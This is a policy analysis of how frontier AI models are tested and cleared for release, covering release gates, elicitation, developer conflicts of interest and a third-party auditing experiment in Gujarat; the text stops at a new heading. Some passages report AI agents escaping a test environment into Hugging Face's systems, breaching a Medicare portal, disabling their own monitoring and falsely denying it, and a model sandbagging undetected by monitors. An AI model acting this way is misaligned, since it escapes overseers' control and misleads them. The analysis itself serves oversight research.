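# Independent Testing and Reproducibility in Frontier AI Release Decisions

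## The steps of a release decision and who can carry them out

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest current level of capability. Before a company such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI releases one, somebody has to judge whether it is safe enough. Most large developers now tie that judgement to a release gate, a rule that a model may be released or used more widely only if it meets stated safety conditions. The gates mainly concern rare and very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, covers harms on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

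A developer sets out its conditions for release in a safety framework, a published policy that names the risks the company tracks, its thresholds, and what it will do when a model reaches one. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. Safeguards are measures that limit harm, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers, or restricting who can use it.

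### Where release gates came from

Frameworks started as voluntary commitments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, dates the first to September 2023, the month Anthropic published its framework. OpenAI published its own in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2025). At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated a framework. According to METR, the companies with a published policy in December 2025 were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

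These policies change often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ninth version in under three years. The OpenAI rules described below come from version 2 of its framework, dated April 2025. The company was rewriting that framework by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Laws have also begun to overlap with the voluntary policies. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices match requirements in California and the European Union.

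### One model, seven jobs

Suppose that a company named Larkfield has nearly finished training a model named Heron. Both are invented, and so are Heron's scores.

The first step is to set the threshold, which Larkfield did before Heron existed. Its framework requires extra safeguards once a model can give real help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological weapon. This is close to OpenAI's "High" level, which requires safeguards before release. OpenAI's next level, "Critical", covers capabilities that open a new route to severe harm, and requires safeguards during development too. These thresholds are described in words, so somebody has to decide what counts as real help. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

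Larkfield has to choose its evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be prevented from doing. It picks 300 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work and decides in advance that a score of 70% will count as a warning. OpenAI similarly sets warning scores in advance for its automated evaluations, and backs up these evaluations with slower "deep dives" such as laboratory studies or expert red-teaming.

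Red-teaming is testing by people or programs that try to make a model or its safeguards fail. Larkfield might pay ten biologists to spend a week trying to get Heron to comply with requests it normally refuses. OpenAI reported for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside red-teamers, who between them spoke 45 languages, tested GPT-4o before its launch in 2024. They worked for several months on snapshots of the model from different stages of training.

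Such a snapshot is a checkpoint, a saved version of a model at one point in its training. Larkfield's staff test the checkpoint of 3 March, but training continues until 20 March, so customers will get a slightly different version of Heron. The checkpoint scores 58% on the first run. The staff then switch to a version without refusal training, give it a search tool and allow it several attempts at each question, and it scores 73% on the same questions. The difference comes from elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, training and effort that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. OpenAI commits to testing at the highest settings, with a version that almost never refuses and the best supporting software available, but still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model might do in the world.

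Interpreting the results is a separate step, because the 70% line is only a proxy for the threshold written in the framework. Heron's score of 73% therefore does not settle whether it has reached that threshold. Larkfield's scientists could argue that the questions are easier than real laboratory work, or that better elicitation would have raised the score further. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own leaders, reads the test report. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive, and the framework allows it to use "holistic judgment" in doing so.

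OpenAI carried out this step twice in 2026 for its model Astra, using a threshold it had written itself. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Less than four weeks later, after more testing, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra did meet the threshold, the first model the company had placed there. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without anyone guiding each step.

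The fifth job is deciding whether and how to release the model. Larkfield can release Heron, release it with a filter on biology questions, offer it only to vetted customers, or hold it back. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the decision and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. The board and the trust must approve the decision if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much the same risk. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI slowed Astra's development, stepped up testing and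 security, and voluntarily told the US government about the delay.

A release decision is rarely made all at once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate protections. For example, Larkfield's engineers may be using Heron well before any customer does.

On release day Larkfield publishes a system card, the report a developer issues with a model to describe its tests and their results. Heron's card gives the 73% and describes the filter but leaves out the 300 questions. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers the company's deployed models together and has to explain whether, in Anthropic's view, their benefits justify their risks. A company can redact information from either kind of document before publishing it.

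The last step is checking after release, and it has the least settled routine. Two months after release, users find a wording that gets past Heron's filter. Someone has to notice, test the filter again and reconsider the decision. Someone should also check whether Larkfield kept the commitments in its framework. Anthropic has committed to reporting noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, usually in the next Risk Report, and to commissioning a third-party review of its compliance about once a year. The review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were good.

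### Who does each job now

Larkfield did nearly everything itself in this story, which is roughly what happens in practice, but other organizations could have done some of the work. A paid contractor can carry out work that the developer specifies. An independent evaluator uses its own methods and reaches its own conclusions, whether or not it accepts a fee. Governments also have testing bodies, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

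| Job | Developer | Paid contractor | Independent evaluator | Government | Who usually does it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | Yes | Can advise | Can propose or criticise | Can set one by law | Developer |
| Choosing the tests | Yes | Within its contract | Yes | Yes | Developer; outsiders add some of their own |
| Running the tests | Yes | Yes | Yes, if given access | Yes, if given access | Developer, with outside testing of selected risks |
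| Interpreting the results | Yes | Can report findings | Yes | Yes | Developer's internal experts and leaders |
| Deciding | Yes | No | Only if given a veto | Only if the law gives it the power | Developer's senior leadership |
| Publishing | Yes | With the client's consent | Yes, within confidentiality terms | Yes | Developer, with some outside reports |
| Checking afterwards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Developer, with occasional outside reviews |

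One person can hold several of these jobs. In late 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness who would develop threat models, run capability evaluations, set risk thresholds and determine when a model needed more safeguards or restrictions (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The arrangement may not have lasted, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded the team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes.

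At other companies, the public cannot easily tell who holds which job. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The researchers often could not tell who made the final decision or held a veto. The scores cover written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice than its document suggests. Five of the companies have since published or updated fuller frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these still sometimes lacked clear decision authority, numerical thresholds and independent audits.

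The developer also controls outside testing. OpenAI, for example, commits to third-party evaluation only if it judges that a release warrants deeper testing, and even then only "when available and feasible".

### Testing a model, checking a claim, auditing a company

People use "external testing" for at least three different activities, and they answer different questions.

A test of a model measures what Heron can do or checks whether its filter works. To run one, the outside team needs the model and a method. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives examples from the launch of GPT-5, including METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete and a virology test from SecureBio, which works on biological risk.

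To check a developer's claim, a reviewer starts from the company's own argument and judges whether the evidence supports it. If Larkfield asserts that Heron cannot meaningfully help a novice make a weapon, the reviewer examines the reasoning and data behind that claim, and may not run any tests. METR (2026) did this for one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, the one on the danger of models automating research and development. METR published a review and then an updated one in which it anticipated changes to the report.

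An audit examines the company as well as the model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define it as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. Auditors might read governance records, interview staff and examine how well the company protects its models from theft. Brundage and colleagues argue for this broad scope because risk does not come from the model alone. For example, Heron could pass every test while Larkfield's staff ran an unfiltered copy on a badly secured server, and testing only the released version would not reveal this.

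Full audits of this kind remain mostly a proposal. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, place the best current practice at the lowest, and consider the top two not yet feasible. Some recent work looks beyond single releases. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside the companies. This assessment was broader than a model test, but it was a pilot and covered one family of risks.

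### Independence and reproducibility

Independence and reproducibility both make a test result easier to believe, but they are easy to confuse. Independence depends on who runs the test. Anthropic, for example, bars its external reviewers from having a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there, and it wants to avoid teams whose income comes entirely from work for Anthropic and similar firms. A test is reproducible if someone else can rerun it from the materials the tester provides and get the same result.

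Independence and reproducibility can exist without each other. If Larkfield published its 300 questions, scoring code and settings, and let anyone use the tested version of Heron, its 73% would be reproducible, even though the company with the most at stake had produced it. If a university laboratory with no ties to Larkfield tested the 3 March checkpoint on secret questions, and Larkfield then withdrew the checkpoint, the laboratory's result would be independent but nobody could repeat it. Outsiders could still attempt a replication, which is a new test of the same claim with fresh data or a different method, but they would struggle to explain a different result.

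OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, falls in between, because outsiders reviewed the tests but OpenAI ran them. The company wanted to know how dangerous the model could become if an attacker retrained it for harm, so its staff retrained it that way themselves and measured the result. OpenAI then asked outside assessors to review the methods and evidence over several weeks, and changed the process in response to some of their recommendations. It did not ask them to repeat the experiment, saying that few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure and expertise to do so.

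Each property guards against a different failure. An evaluator with no stake in the answer can still make a scoring mistake, and other people will find it only if they can see the materials. Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be transparent and reproducible wherever feasible, but they also want the criteria protected against gaming. These aims conflict because once Larkfield's 300 questions are public, its next model may well be trained on them.

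## How developers test and clear their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules on who may clear a model for release. At each company, employees run most of the tests and the chief executive takes part in the decision.

### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI's own staff test a model first. In August 2026 a company spokesperson told Constantin that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Results from automated tests go into a Capabilities Report. If a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI also prepares a Safeguards Report, which describes the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains.

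Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group. Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms. It also appoints the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them too weak and propose changes. It may ask outside experts for an opinion on the evidence but does not have to.

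The group only advises. The framework defines "leadership" as the chief executive or someone they designate, so one person can accept the remaining risk and order the release. That person can also decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster" a decision.

The board can reverse the chief executive's decisions or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. When OpenAI made the committee independent in 2024, it said that company leaders would brief the members on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee could delay a release. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University chairs the committee. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose board the committee is part of, added Paul Christiano, who had worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government. The committee is the strongest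 internal check in the procedure, but the framework does not require its approval before a release, and the committee gets much of its information from the leaders it oversees.

The chief executive also has the main say over the rules. The advisory group makes recommendations on proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, and leadership decides, as it does for releases. OpenAI has a different process for changing its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements. Several executives may propose changes, the legal department manages the process, and material changes go to the board committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary for oversight. OpenAI commits to publishing those changes and its reasons within 30 days of making them, so the public may learn of a change only after it has taken effect.

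### Anthropic's procedure

At Anthropic, a safety officer called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes release decisions together with the chief executive, and so has more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group. But the officer is still an employee, and helps make decisions under a policy that he or she is also responsible for enforcing. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually hear of a decision only afterwards.

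An earlier version of Anthropic's policy gave staff a way to report breaches anonymously. Under that version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed policy changes, and the board approved them after consulting the trust. So Anthropic's rules require board approval earlier in the process than OpenAI's do, at least for policy changes.

The policy has changed a good deal since 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the original policy, which defined levels of capability and the protections each would require. The original also committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 in February, saying that it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over two years and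 that the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The company updated its policy page again in May (Anthropic, 2026). Such quick revision lets the policy take in new evidence, but it also means that a promise made about one model may no longer apply to the next.

### The decider gains from the release

A release brings in revenue, helps a company keep up with its competitors and supports its value to investors. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) relayed reports that, by September 2026, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion and Anthropic's draft prospectus set out a path to more than $2 trillion. The people who clear a model therefore have a lot to lose from a delay, which may make the case for release easier for them to believe, even if they are sincere.

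OpenAI's framework also makes allowances for competition. The company may lower its requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions limit the company, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. The clause dates from April 2025. Before then, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk.

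Companies in other industries try to contain this conflict by giving some staff the job of challenging the decision. Stelling and colleagues looked for such arrangements when they scored the twelve safety frameworks in December 2025, and they gave quotations and reasons for every mark. The median mark for having an executive whose main job is risk was 0%. Anthropic got 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each got 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve got 0% for involving internal auditors. Some of the scoring is a matter of judgement, and a company could have a good internal audit team that its framework never mentions, but an outsider could not count on that.

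The most direct evidence that leaders can set safety concerns aside is a New York Times report of 29 September 2026, as related by Basu. It said that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This is one newspaper's account, and staff at any large company give some warnings that turn out to be wrong. The report also concerns security during development more than the release of a particular product.

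In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, describes what happened and how the company plans to prevent a repeat. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report showed that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws, and that a monitoring tool had raised an alert as early as 27 June. More testing would not have fixed this problem, because OpenAI already had the information and did not respond well enough to it.

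Earlier reports also raised concerns about commercial pressure. The Washington Post in 2024 and the Financial Times in 2025 reported that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing as it hurried to launch new models. Those reports describe earlier models and procedures, and OpenAI's delay of Astra in 2026 shows that the company does not always put the launch date first.

### Weak elicitation can turn a fail into a pass

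The developer usually controls how hard the testers try. Suppose Larkfield's next model can do 60% of a set of dangerous tasks, and the company's threshold for extra safeguards is 50%. If the testers use ordinary prompts and basic tools that bring out only four fifths of the model's ability, it scores 0.8 × 60% = 48% and passes without them.

Only the elicitation has to change for the result to change:

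| Share of the model's ability that the test brings out | Reported score | Result against a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 42% | Passes |
| 80% | 48% | Passes |
| 90% | 54% | Needs more safeguards |
| 100% | 60% | Needs more safeguards |

Larkfield can report the 48% honestly, because the model did score that in the test. A reader of the system card could not tell this model from a safer one whose full ability was 48%. When testing elicits only four fifths of a model's ability, any model whose true ability lies between 50% and 62.5% will score below the 50% threshold.

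The gap in this example is not extreme. Larkfield's earlier model, Heron, rose from 58% to 73% with better elicitation, so its first run also achieved about four fifths of the later score. The staff could have stopped after the first run. Stopping is tempting when a score is just below the threshold, because the launch can go ahead. People are more likely to look for mistakes in the test when the score is just above it.

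One remedy is a safety margin. If Larkfield believes its tests may bring out only four fifths of a model's ability, it can lower the warning line from 50% to 40%, and the score of 48% will then trigger a closer look. The drawback is that if the tests in fact bring out nearly all of a model's ability, a model whose full ability is only 45% will trigger one too. Larkfield also has to estimate how much of a model's ability its tests bring out, which is hard to do without knowing the full ability.

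OpenAI accounts for this problem in its rules by treating test results as a lower bound. The company also says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. It did so with Astra on 7 August 2026. OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" in the framework but doesn't give a number, so it is less clear how large a margin it applies when scores are lower.

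A newer difficulty is that a model may sandbag, meaning that it deliberately performs worse in a test than it could. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reported that the model could sandbag without detection by OpenAI's monitors when told to evade them. Because OpenAI asked for this behaviour, the result does not show that Astra sandbagged in its real evaluations. It does show that reading the model's written reasoning, one of the main ways of checking for sandbagging, might not reveal it. The Preparedness Framework calls for finding a form of elicitation that overcomes sandbagging or, failing that, assuming a cautious upper bound on the model's ability.

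These doubts apply mainly to low scores, because few results can show that a model cannot do something. A tester who watches a model break into a well-protected system knows that it can do so, however poor the elicitation was. OpenAI had this kind of evidence that Astra had reached the Critical level. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new set of 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. OpenAI reported that while working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

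### Thresholds leave room for interpretation

Developers have to compare even a perfect measurement with a threshold written in words. OpenAI's High level for biology requires "meaningful" help to a novice, and its Critical level for cybersecurity refers to attacks on "many" well-protected systems. Reasonable experts could disagree about what counts as "meaningful" or "many".

OpenAI's two documents define severe harm differently. The *Preparedness Framework* sets the bar at thousands of casualties or vast economic damage, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI explains that the documents have different purposes, and the second has to fit legal definitions. But the meaning of a claim that a model's risk of "severe harm" is acceptable depends on which definition is used.

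Astra tested one of the framework's firmest rules. Version 2 requires OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that on 18 August 2026 OpenAI said the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building.

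By then OpenAI had paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and had continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted a large training run on 28 August, after bringing in new safety and security requirements. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, says the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

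OpenAI can argue that it followed its halt rule, because it had set new requirements before restarting the large run. Someone who read the rule as requiring a full stop until OpenAI had written down a Critical standard would probably say it did not. Under the framework, OpenAI decides whether it complied.

Stelling and colleagues found the same vagueness across the industry. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could avoid much of the vagueness today. They also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification, and that outsiders struggle to tell a sensible revision from a retreat when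 a company does not publish a change log.

Critics also complain that a company's published evaluation report may give high scores in biology or cybersecurity and then conclude that the model is below the threshold, without explaining why the scores support that conclusion or what score would have changed it. A developer may be right to discount a high score, because many tests consist of short, self-contained tasks that demand little memory, and a model can do well on them and still fail at a project that takes weeks. But readers need to see that reasoning, because the scores alone would lead them to the opposite conclusion.

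The Preparedness Framework says that OpenAI will set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard. OpenAI's September post on Astra reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, a large improvement on the 59% for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The post does not give the rate that Astra had to reach or explain how much danger remains in the other 8.5%, some of which OpenAI's other layers of protection would presumably catch.

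### Outsiders cannot see a skipped test

A system card describes the tests that the developer ran and chose to report. If Larkfield never tests whether Heron can help with a chemical weapon, the card will have no section on chemical weapons, and readers may assume that the risk was too small to mention. They would see the same card if Larkfield ran the test and left out a bad result.

Careful readers can sometimes spot gaps in what a developer reports. The system card OpenAI published with GPT-5.4 covered GPT-5.4 Thinking but not GPT-5.4 Pro, and people noticed because the two versions had different names. A single test missing from a long card would have been much harder to notice.

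Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI made that decision internally, and the public learned of it only after the break-in. OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. It also keeps a public log of changes to the Astra system card, where it recorded on 22 September that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions (OpenAI, 2026). Such a log lets readers see when a test changes, but they still cannot see tests that were never included in the card.

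By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In one case from June, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not hear of it until September.

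On 20 October OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence, but that the company had no satisfying explanation for it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

The 19 cases include only incidents that OpenAI detected and chose to publish, and the company does not give the number of tasks its agents completed without trouble. The count therefore cannot show how often the agents misbehave. A company that looked less carefully, or published less, would appear safer. The cases do show that months can pass between an incident and its disclosure, during which a company may make release decisions that outsiders cannot properly judge.

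### What developers can do that outsiders cannot

Despite these problems, developers have good reasons to test their own models. They know how they trained the model, can remove its refusal training, and can test any checkpoint without asking for permission or waiting for access. Outside testers often join late and work to short deadlines.

Early testing matters most when a model could cause harm before its release. OpenAI's concerns about Astra came from internal evaluations during development. The day after concluding that it could not rule out Critical capability, OpenAI announced that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. It also said it had begun monitoring the model whenever it acted as an agent, including during training and evaluation. A tester who first saw the model a few weeks before launch could not have prompted those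 steps in time.

Developers also sometimes accept safeguards that use more computing, interrupt work or delay access to a model. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company stops the process that triggered it. OpenAI also released Astra in stages, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers were to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers could use its strongest cybersecurity abilities.

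In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. This is the best-known case of a company holding back. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. This delayed the income from a general release of what was then its most capable model, which is hard to explain if commercial pressure always determines release decisions. Calling a model too dangerous to sell may also be good advertising, but I doubt that was the main motive, because outside reviewers of the public evidence found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws.

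On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The company had relied in April on choosing who could use the earlier model, but from June it relied much more on safeguards to recognise dangerous requests from anyone. The two-month gap gave the selected organisations time to repair some of their software before models of this class became widely available.

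Other companies have since taken a similar approach. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis by the technology consultancy Futurum Group, compares Anthropic's restrictions with OpenAI's limits on Astra and with Google's decision to offer a more permissive cybersecurity version of Gemini only to vetted defenders. In each case the developer decided whom to trust. Anthropic also made its own judgments that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release widely and that the safeguards on Fable 5 were good enough. Once Fable 5 was on sale, anyone could try to get past those safeguards, but testing the same model without them still required Anthropic's permission.

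## Who chooses and pays the outside tester

A developer that brings in an outside tester usually chooses the tester and often pays it. This gives the tester a reason to please the developer, because a failed test can delay a valuable release and an unhappy developer can hire someone else next time. Financial auditors, credit rating agencies and pollution auditors have long worked on similar terms, and researchers have measured how much this distorts their reports.

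### When honesty costs the tester money

Suppose Larkfield hires Brightwater, an invented testing firm, to examine Heron, and Brightwater's staff find that the model fails. If they report the failure, Larkfield may hire a different tester next time, but if they report a pass, someone may later discover that it was false.

Let V be the value of Brightwater's future work for Larkfield, and p the chance that reporting a failure loses that work. L is what Brightwater would lose if someone exposed a false pass, perhaps through a fine or the departure of other clients, and q is the chance of exposure. A firm that cared only about money would report the failure when

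qL > pV

Suppose V is $2 million and p is 0.5. An honest report then costs Brightwater 0.5 × $2 million = $1 million on average. L is also $2 million, but the chance of exposure is only 5%, so a false pass costs 0.05 × $2 million = $100,000 on average, a tenth as much. If nothing else changed, an honest report would be cheaper only if the chance of exposure were above 50%.

A regulator could raise q with back-checks, in which a second team repeats some of the tests. It could lower p by assigning testers to developers at random, so that Larkfield could not replace Brightwater after a bad result. Some pressure would remain, since Larkfield might still cancel other work it gives Brightwater. The table uses assumed values, with random assignment cutting p to 10% and more back-checks raising q to 20%.

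| Arrangement | Expected cost of an honest fail (pV) | Expected cost of a false pass (qL) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield chooses, few back-checks | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | False pass |
| Larkfield chooses, more back-checks | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | False pass |
| Random assignment, few back-checks | $200,000 | $100,000 | False pass |
| Random assignment, more back-checks | $200,000 | $400,000 | Honest fail |

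With these numbers, neither reform works without the other. If the regulator could completely remove the threat to Brightwater's business, p would be zero and even a small chance of exposure would be enough. The regulator could also raise L, for instance by taking away the licence of any firm it caught.

Many testers would report the failure even if doing so lost them money. But the pressure can also affect people who mean to be honest. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. It also cites a comparison of ratings given to the same companies by two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more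 when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, as the inequality predicts for a larger V.

Banks also shopped around for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that could not get the top rating for a package of securities from one agency would go to another that would give it, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Investors relied on those ratings, and many of the securities contained risky mortgages that lost their value when the housing market collapsed.

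### The experiment in Gujarat

The best direct evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

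The rules included some sensible safeguards. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports, and an audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their study, would cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

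The researchers worked with the regulator to try a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever they reported.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
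- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers sent the colleges to re-measure pollution at some of those plants too, to compare the auditors' honesty under the two systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the back-checks found only 19% in that range. The auditors seem to have made up numbers that were low enough to pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings.

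The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly for the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding better auditors. Some false reporting continued. For airborne particles, the auditors still reported far more plants just under the limit than the back-checks found there.

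The plants also changed their behaviour. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues explain that plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor, because the regulator saved its serious threats mostly for extreme violations. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

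Because the researchers introduced the reforms as a package, they could not tell how much each one contributed. Auditors' reported readings jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect their pay, but this evidence is weaker because the researchers did not randomise the timing. They argue that the reforms work only in combination. Without back-checks, auditors could take the higher fee without reporting more accurately, and without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. The researchers tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the four economists' research network, J-PAL, reports that in 2015 the regulator issued guidelines that require random assignment.

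Applying this system to AI would be difficult for several reasons. A back-check can expose a false report only when two honest teams would get nearly the same result. Gujarat's limit for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and everyone measured it with the same kind of equipment. AI thresholds are often written in words rather than numbers, and better elicitation alone raised Heron's score from 58% to 73%, so a higher score from a second team would not prove that Brightwater had lied.

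Only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model in depth, far fewer than the 42 audit firms that worked for the study's plants in the first year. A new tester also needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in industries with this problem, such as financial auditing, though these also give the two sides more time to become friendly.

The biggest difference may be that Gujarat had a regulator that could shut a plant down. Honest reports reduced pollution there because they went to that regulator. If an AI tester reports mainly to the developer, a more honest report may not change anything.

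### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

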